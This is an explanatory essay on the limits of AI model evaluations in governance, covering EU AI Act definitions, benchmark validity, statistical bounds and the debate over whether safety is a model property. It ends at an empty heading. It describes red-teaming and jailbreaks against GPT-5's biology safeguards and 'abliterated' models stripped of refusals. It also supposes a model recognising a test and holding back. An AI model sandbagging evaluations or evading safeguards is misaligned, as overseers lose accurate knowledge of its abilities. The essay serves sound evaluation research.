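# What evaluations of AI models can and cannot do in AI governance

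## Models, systems, products and the tests applied to them

An AI model evaluation is a test of a trained neural network. Evaluators give the network questions or tasks, score its outputs, and report the score as a fact about that network. Developers test models before releasing them, government institutes and private groups run further tests, and buyers consult the scores when choosing between models. Almost everyone, however, uses a model through a product, in which a company has added instructions, tools, filters and an interface. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluation work concentrates too much on the model. In their example, a vision model that recognises objects well during parking does not make a self-driving car safe, because the car also has to steer and avoid obstacles. How far a test of the model can support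 a conclusion about the product is still disputed, but companies and governments already base decisions on model tests.

### One model on its way to a hiring tool

An AI model starts with its weights, the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Weights stored on a server have no instructions, web access or customers. The company that trained them is responsible for them. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, that company becomes a "provider" once it puts the model on the market under its own name, whether free or paid.

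The company then opens an interface for programmers, usually called an API, through which other firms' software sends text to the model and gets text back. The API can add components that are not part of the model's weights. When OpenAI released its GPT-5 models in August 2025, it let API customers attach their own standing message to every prompt from their users, and it screened traffic to its main reasoning model for help with biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's published account of the models and their tests, a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a second model judged whether the user could safely see the answer. Customers also need information about the model they are building on. Model providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's duties. In its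 Transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published, signatories commit to documenting the model and informing firms that intend to build it into their own systems.

The same company then turns the model into a chatbot by adding a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user types anything), web search, links to outside accounts such as email, usage limits, and a page to type into. It is now the provider of both a model and a system. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, the duties for models continue to apply in addition to the duties for systems.

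A different firm might use the API to build a tool that ranks job applications. It writes instructions about what makes a good candidate, feeds in the applications, turns the model's answers into scores, and decides what a recruiter sees. Under the Act, this firm is a "downstream provider" and the employer who uses the tool is the "deployer". The employer adds its own vacancies and applicants, a cut-off score, and a recruiter who may or may not read the applications at the bottom of the list. The laboratory that trained the model ran its tests without access to any of this.

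Real models spread in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model would reach users through ChatGPT, the API and Amazon's cloud service AWS. The makers of the coding agent Devin built it into their product on launch day.

### The definitions in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can affect physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping until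 they are placed on the market. Article 3 does not define "AI model" on its own.

Two further definitions concern the most powerful models. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model can presumably stop meeting this standard just because better ones appear. A "systemic risk" must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the firms that build on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants does harm and may well break the law, but the risk is not systemic in this sense if any mediocre model would have done the same.

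Article 3 also defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this kind. An evaluator can ask whether the hiring tool does its job, but it is much less clear what that question would mean for the weights. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change any of these definitions.

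### What evaluators do

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. A standard set used to compare many models is called a benchmark. Question sets can measure capability, meaning what a model can do. For example, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 models 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The median expert scored 22.1%, and every model in the comparison scored higher. Question sets can also measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. OpenAI sends its models requests that its policies forbid, and a grading model counts the unsafe replies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a high score does not necessarily carry over to real use. Developers can optimise for a benchmark, and a model's training data may have included the questions.

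In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to take many steps without help. One of OpenAI's tests put models inside an emulated computer network with standard hacking software and an attacker's objective. The test had five scenarios, with 30 attempts at each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, completed none of them. Such results go out of date quickly. Thirteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a different cybersecurity test.

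Red-teamers attack a model or system to find out how it fails. For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours over ten days trying to extract weapons information through the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. OpenAI judged that three of these drew out something specific enough to be of practical use, and that its monitor, a separate part of the system, would have blocked all three. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

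An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing how they manage a task with and without it. CSET cites a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks. It found that differences in participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model. Uplift studies come closest to the question policymakers care about, but they are also the hardest to standardise, because results vary with the testers' skill, teamwork and even mood. CSET puts uplift studies and red-teaming in a separate class from tests of a model's outputs, because both depend on people as well as on the model.

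All of these results depend on elicitation, the work evaluators do to bring out a model's full capabilities. They may write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time, or retrain the model so that it stops refusing. This can change the results enormously. SecureBio, an outside group that tests for biological risk, gave agent tasks to two versions of gpt-5-thinking. The version with safety training refused every prompt, while the "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had prepared for testing, substantially outperformed experienced human participants. More attempts can also change the result. An earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, failed one of the network scenarios in all 16 attempts, but succeeded once when OpenAI raised the number to 30. OpenAI therefore calls its capability results a lower bound. A failed test shows only that the model failed with the effort those evaluators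 made, and someone who tries harder may succeed.

### Evaluation, audit, monitoring and certification

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable. An evaluation produces a finding about how a model or system behaved under stated conditions. An audit checks conduct or claims against a rule, and an auditor may never need to run the model. The Code of Practice contains a task of this sort. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask companies to check at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework. (That is a company checking itself, which is the weakest form of audit.)

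Monitoring starts when the model goes on the market and ends when the provider retires it. It draws on user feedback, incident reports, bug bounties and other sources that laboratory tests do not include.

Certification is a declaration, by someone with the standing to make it, that a product meets set requirements. The nearest procedure in the EU AI Act is conformity assessment, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Test results can support a certificate, but a report of good scores is not itself a certificate. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 essay from the research group TAIRC, describes a developer's model card as "a structured disclosure, not a certification", and adds that a self-assessment, an external audit and a regulator's examination give different kinds of assurance.

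### Where the boundary blurs

In practice, the line between the model (the weights) and the system (everything a company adds) is less clear than it has looked so far.

Leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers models, not AI systems, but in the glossary Samwald and colleagues allow for many versions of the same "model", which may be tuned for different purposes, have access to different tools or have different safeguards. For most purposes, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. It means a single version only when a company compares models. Under the chapter, companies should also consider, as far as they can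 foresee them, the software around the model and the computing power available to it.

The Code's definition treats different versions as the same model. This is sensible for assessing risk, since an attacker will choose the weakest version, but it makes scores harder to interpret. "The model refused 99% of harmful requests" could be true of one version and false of another. The Act has some of the same ambiguity. Systems supply tools, but under European Commission guidance, a model's tool use and autonomy can determine whether it counts as a model with systemic risk.

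In August 2025, the product that ChatGPT users knew as GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller versions that took over when a user reached a usage limit, and a software router that chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each question. The OpenAI system card covers these parts very unevenly.

| Part of GPT-5 | What OpenAI reported about it |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | Safety and capability tests, and most of the outside red-teaming |
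| gpt-5-main, the fast model | Safety tests, factual accuracy, health questions |
| Mini and nano versions | Four standard safety tests in an appendix; capability tests for some |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro, the reasoning model with more computing per answer | Biology tests; for safety, OpenAI relied on the gpt-5-thinking results |
| Monitors for biological content | Accuracy figures from ChatGPT agent; red-teamers attacked them along with the rest |
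| ChatGPT's links to outside accounts | A two-week attack by two outside groups, with 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| Router | No results for its choices |

OpenAI also tested the whole product end to end inside ChatGPT, so some of that work may have passed through the router. But there is no figure for how often the router picked the wrong model, and the choice mattered. On one set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe reply 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. If the router sends a share *p* of such prompts to the reasoning model, the product's unsafe rate (ignoring filters and the smaller versions) is

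0.005*p* + 0.066(1 − *p*).

The product's rate is about 1.1% if *p* is 0.9 and about 6% if *p* is 0.1, so it can't be calculated from the two models' scores alone. Users could also influence *p*, because the router responded to phrases such as "think hard about this", and OpenAI kept retraining the router on live data after publishing the card.

The router malfunctioned at launch, and OpenAI had to fix it within days (Fortune, 2025). Fortune quoted a customer for whom the product felt like magic when routing worked and broken when it didn't. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This also removed a safeguard, because the router had been sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models better suited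 to them, The Decoder reported. OpenAI justified the change on the grounds that its newer default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be a good reason, but it relies on a model's score to judge the safety of a product that had just lost that safeguard, and benchmark scores alone don't show how distressed users fared afterwards.

The difficulty remains now that the router is gone. In late 2026, the model that answers in ChatGPT depends on the user's subscription. An OpenAI help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free and Go users, while GPT-6 Astra powers an option on some of the more expensive plans. Asking whether ChatGPT is safe therefore means asking at least two questions, one about each model, and probably more.

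Companies and governments use model-level results mainly to choose between models, to decide whether a powerful model may go on the market and with what safeguards, and to monitor it after release for new abilities or failures. These decisions are largely about the model or a group of its versions. A fourth use is disputed, which is to certify that a particular product, such as the hiring tool, is safe or lawful because its underlying model got good results.

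## What a test result says about a model

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot, contains an unusually detailed safety result. Anthropic took 328 held-out prompts, sampled five responses to each, and compared the responses with a fixed refusal. For four of the prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than the refusal. A hasty reader could shorten this to "Claude 2 is 99% safe", which leaves out what was tested and how.

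A full statement of a test result has five parts: *this version* of the model, with *this setup*, on *these tasks*, scored by *this grader*, got *this score*. The short version is a claim about the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". This also applies to safety results, because changing any of the five parts can change the conclusion.

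### Changing one part at a time

Versions of a model that share a name can behave very differently, as SecureBio found with gpt-5-thinking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators record more than a label such as "GPT-4", including the API endpoint, the date of access, a checksum of the weights, and any quantization (rounding the weights so that the model runs with less computing power).

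A test's setup includes the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power. On long tasks, the result depends heavily on the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the time horizon of the best models on narrow cybersecurity tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

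More computing raises scores on some tests much more than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far larger token budgets than usual. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, rose by 11.9 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely between models. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, rose by 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Most users have no answer key, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant to them.

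Small changes to a test's tasks can also change scores substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, measured safety rose by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 9.2 points. The grader also changed, because software can read a chosen letter but another model had to judge the free answers. The score differences therefore reflect the whole test procedure, including the grader, rather than a change in the models.

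Graders also make mistakes. Gringras calculated that using a keyword search for refusals instead of a judging model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a study that compared automated graders with two human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Text matching scored 0.049, a single judging model scored 0.567, and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.835.

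A score needs a unit and a margin of error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's four prompts in 328 that the true rate per prompt could plausibly lie between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive responses, and Anthropic sampled 1,640 of them. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses, which was between 4 and 20 if one was enough to count a prompt. Margins of error are rare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

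### Internal, external and construct validity

A fully stated result can still be a bad basis for a conclusion. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) and a template safety framework from the evaluation group METR (2025) both recommend that evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Researchers who study benchmarks usually add construct validity, a term from psychological testing.

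A test has internal validity if the score reflects what the model did rather than a fault in the test. Caban cites an airline booking benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, presumably because some requests should end with the booking unchanged. A model that scored 40% on such a benchmark might have almost no ability to book flights.

External validity is the extent to which a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam and its marking are sound, but the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The questions are therefore an unrepresentative sample of mathematics, and a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

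A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The original plan for Gringras's study included a set of questions meant to test sycophancy, but Gringras later realised that they tested factual recall about AI. Gringras kept the questions as a control and used a real sycophancy benchmark in their place. Running the original questions again would not have exposed the mistake because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can keep producing the same score while missing much of what it is meant to measure.

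Mistakes of this kind are easier to make with safety than with arithmetic, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. In Bean and colleagues' review, nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. About half of all the benchmarks reviewed came with no evidence of construct validity.

### Five sets of prompts, five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much these choices matter by recombining the parts of five safety benchmarks. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is everything that turns a response into a verdict, including the judging model, its instructions, the marking scale and the cut-off. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to agree. The paper pairs every prompt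 set with every scorer, making 25 combinations, 20 of them new.

The study tested 13 open models. Four were standard models of modest size, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Three were "abliterated", meaning altered to stop them refusing, and six were popular fine-tunes, which other developers had trained further for purposes such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer, so any difference between scorers on a given prompt set comes from the marking.

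The clearest case is the prompt set from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for in an unsafe response | Share of responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | No refusal, with specific and convincing content | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a policy, at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale | about 29% |
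| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The models and their answers are the same in every row. The top row alone would alarm a regulator who might be fairly relaxed if shown only the bottom row.

Across the study, the estimated unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 when only the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, which seems right with so few models, and the gap was narrower among the standard models than among the altered ones. The study also can't separate the effect of the judging model from that of its instructions or its cut-off. These limits don't affect the result in the table, where changing only the scorer lowers the unsafe rate for the same answers from 97% to 12%.

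The benchmarks were fairly consistent in which models they ranked as most and least safe, but much less consistent in how they ranked the models in between. One finance model's position in the ranking of 13 models varied across nine places, depending on the combination of prompts and scorer.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked construct validity for each type of harm. If "privacy" means the same thing in every benchmark, models that do badly on privacy in one benchmark should do badly on it in the others. This agreement should be stronger than the agreement between privacy and unrelated harms within a single benchmark. For privacy it was much weaker, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.69. Hate and political campaigning failed in the same way. Fraud passed, at 0.84 against 0.81, and so did three other categories by even smaller margins. The researchers matched categories by name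 only, so they treat this as exploratory. But the prompts that divided the scorers most illustrate the problem. When a user asks how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation and others only step-by-step instructions, so "safe on privacy" could mean that a model gives no substantial explanation or only that it leaves out the steps.

Yu and colleagues' January 2026 review examined 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for risks that the designers had already identified, 89% used fixed data, and 68% used isolated single exchanges. These choices are partly reasonable, because designers need to test for known risks and fixed data make results easier to compare. The widespread use of pass/fail scoring is harder to defend. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the proportion of responses in one of two classes,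 such as harmful or harmless, so a rude joke and a usable poison recipe could each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

The review makes ten recommendations. Among other things, benchmark designers should list the risks they leave out, justify their severity scales, fix and record the exact version of everything (including the judging model and its instructions), and call their results "observed frequencies" instead of "probabilities". Calling a pass rate a probability of harm would present a count of what happened in the test as a prediction about future use.

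### What a failed test leaves open

A model that writes a working exploit in a test has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the test didn't bring out the model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) was early to argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but that no amount of extra testing of the current kind will establish upper bounds.

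GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. A project called Naptime later put new software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Evaluators could not have known from the first result how much ability the test had missed, because there is no principled way to tell when a test has drawn out everything a model can do.

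Barnett and Thiergart allowed an exception for misuse. Evaluators who want to know what criminals could do with a model only have to be better than the criminals at eliciting its dangerous abilities, and don't have to find the limit of those abilities. They may also have advantages, such as access to a version that doesn't refuse requests. They lose most of this lead if someone steals or publishes the weights. The exception doesn't apply to an AI system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had elicited.

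Later work has mostly supported the asymmetry and made it more precise. None of the models AISI tested could complete a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the evaluators allowed at least 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, they would all have looked incapable. AISI advises plotting the score against the computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. A low score there is better evidence of a real limit, though different tools or software might still raise the score.

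Rules and proposals for developers increasingly take this into account. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that providers publish each capability result as a lower bound, with the test conditions, so that firms building on the model know what the provider did and didn't try.

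Even so, a failed test can be strong evidence if the test was likely to succeed on a model with the ability. Kaur shows how to calculate the strength of that evidence. If a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, because the team fails against 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If the team succeeds against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, the same failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To know the 90% figure, evaluators need to try their methods first on a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods work on them. A control can still mislead if the new model recognises the test and holds back when the reference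 model didn't.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim therefore holds if it means that failing a test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. But failing a well-designed test can make it much less likely that the model has the ability. A gap in testing is also not necessarily a sign of hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the risks of AI seriously, describes such gaps as a source of uncertainty, not as proof that a dangerous ability exists.

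A success is evidence of a capability only if the test is internally valid. The airline agents, for example, passed by doing nothing. Even in a valid test, a single success shows only that a model can do something, not how often it will succeed or whether it would try unprompted.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

A single harmful reply in a test of how a model tends to behave proves that the model can give harmful replies. If every reply is harmless, evaluators can estimate an upper limit on how often the model is likely to give harmful ones, but they can't rule them out.

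Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The evaluator then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time.

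Even a low failure rate can mean many failures when a product has many users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If each test stands for one conversation, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day at 10 million conversations a day. But 0.1% is an upper bound, so the true number might be 50 or zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Lowering the bound to ten failures a day would take about 3 million tests with no failures.

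A test run with no failures is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates the difference for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing. Kaur concludes that no passive benchmark of feasible size is enough for very rare and catastrophic failures, and that developers will have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

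The bound of 3/*n* also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Benchmark designers tend to write a limited number of templates and then vary the wording. Suppose the 3,000 tests are really 120 templates with 25 variations each, and the results within a template are slightly correlated, at 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4,

which leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent tests. As a rough estimate, the upper bound rises to 0.34%, or 34,000 failures a day. An imperfect grader makes things worse. If it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles, even with fully independent tests.

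A larger benchmark or a better grader can fix these problems, but neither will help if the test inputs differ from what people type, because the bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose a model fails in 2% of real conversations, but only in long ones, and all 3,000 tests are single questions. The product would fail 200,000 times a day, but the test would find no failures, even with 3 million single questions. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption that connects the test inputs to real use.

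That assumption looks doubtful for the most widely used benchmarks. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. This difference is partly deliberate, because both benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. A test made up of attacks may well overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

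Evaluators could draw their tests at random from real conversations, which would restore the bound for the period they sampled, as long as people kept using the product in the same way. No such conversations exist before release, and afterwards usually only the company that runs the product has them.

Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to weight each benchmark result by how common that kind of request is in real use:

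calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Requests for hateful or toxic content were nearly three times as common in a public collection of real chats. Multiplying each type's frequency by the share the model did not refuse gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries and about seven for hate and toxicity. These estimates are more informative than the refusal rates alone, but they correct only for how often each type of request occurs. They still depend on the assumption that the model refuses real users' requests for hateful content as often as it refuses the benchmark's version.

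## Whether safety can be a property of a model

Counting a model's failures requires deciding which of its responses are failures. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the response alone usually doesn't contain enough information to decide. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the file, which the model writing the email never receives, so the only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

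### The argument from missing context

The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, how and where.
2. The model often lacks this information, and a user with bad intentions can withhold it.
3. The model alone therefore can't settle whether an output is safe.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

This is a different problem from jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix. A criminal who wants a persuasive email doesn't need a jailbreak, because writing persuasive emails is an ordinary use of the model. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a strictly accurate model to summarise real news stories, then add misleading framing. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content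 did.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the subject consented. Even though the model lacks this context, they say in their correction that refusing to produce any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, and that developers can try to enforce it in the model, at least if they keep the weights private.

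The essay is mainly about misuse. It says its argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. It excludes the risk of people relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice, because it says studying models makes sense for that risk.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe concludes that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either approach are unhelpful.

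This summary rejects the conclusion about where defences belong, at least as a general rule, but doesn't dispute that harm depends on context or that models often lack that context. The conclusion follows from missing context only with the further premise that a defence inside the model is of little use if the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. O'Keefe would presumably reject that premise, and the correction about nude images is a counterexample to it.

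The two sides also mean different things by "model property", so both can be right about the same case. Narayanan and Kapoor would call safety a model property if people could answer safety questions by looking at the model alone. O'Keefe calls it a model property whenever intervening at the model level makes sense.

Whether a model should refuse a type of request without knowing its purpose depends on the costs. Suppose a share *q* of these requests comes from people who would do harm. Each harmful request does an average harm *H*, and refusal prevents a share *e* of that harm. Refusing a legitimate user costs *C*. A blanket refusal is then worthwhile if

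*e* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

Neither side uses this formula, but it captures much of their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that *e* is often small, because attackers can disguise the request or get the same help elsewhere, and that the total burden on legitimate users is often large. O'Keefe's position requires the inequality to hold only for some types of request.

A law teacher commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil objected that its title, at least, overstated the case. People can misuse planes and medicines too, but governments still require them to be safe in ordinary and even somewhat careless use. The objection is fair for accidents, but the essay was mostly about malicious users.

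### Later versions of both positions

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They now called the weakness of trained refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable. They rejected giving the model more information about the user as a remedy, because it would break the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create new ways to steal personal data. But they credited training with reducing harmful and biased outputs and with hindering casual attackers.

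A system outside the model could verify the missing information about a user and act on it without passing it to the model. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking identity documents, institutional affiliations or government certificates, sorting the model's outputs into categories, and releasing some categories only to users with the right credentials. A virologist and an anonymous stranger could then get different answers to the same question. This would weaken the premise about missing context, but the checks would happen outside the model, where Narayanan and Kapoor say most defences should be.

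In later work on AI agents, *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. They propose requiring agents to reach a minimum score on a test before deployment. They prefer this to relying on lawsuits afterwards, partly because governments and officials often have legal immunity. They are more cautious about private companies, since approval rules could restrict innovation and personal liberty. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) likewise describes a mandate for "certain deployment contexts". Under these proposals, the agent is designed to refuse, but whether the law requires it to refuse depends on where it is deployed.

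Agents also complicate the premise that a model lacks context. In the 2025 version of the phishing example, the model writes one email, and only the attacker's software connects it to the rest of the attack. An agent that finds the victims, writes the emails and uses the stolen passwords has far more evidence of an attack. Attackers can still split the work between several models or lie about its purpose, so the extra context helps most against attackers who give one agent the whole job.

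*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) presents a recent version of the sceptical view. The fallacy is believing that a system is safe because its developer has put a conscience into its most visible part. Singhal points out that a model can't independently establish a deployer's purpose, a user's unstated intentions or what other software will do with its output. Singhal also separates safety from security. Under an international standard, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security usually means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner. Singhal classes developers' published safety frameworks as security because they mostly test whether a model stays within limits that the developer chose.

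This is a good objection to letting a company decide which risks the public should accept, but a weaker one to safeguards inside models. O'Keefe could agree with Singhal that these safeguards are necessary but not sufficient, and that their effectiveness is an open empirical question.

### Measuring, reducing and answering for a risk

Much of this dispute conflates three questions that can have different answers: where people can measure a risk, where they can best reduce it, and who should be responsible for it. For example, evaluators might measure a model's knowledge of virology, while a company that makes synthetic DNA does the most to reduce the risk by screening its orders. Neither fact determines who should pay if an attack succeeds.

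Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the idea of safe models persists partly because it would make responsibility simple. A developer would be liable only if its model failed to meet a safety guarantee. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, just as they profit from beneficial uses, but that the law has no tool to enforce this. O'Keefe and colleagues consider duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. Singhal would also trace responsibility to the people who supplied the training data, ranked the model's outputs, wrote its principles and set its test thresholds. Under all three accounts, a developer can be responsible for harm that happens far from the model.

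### Four cases

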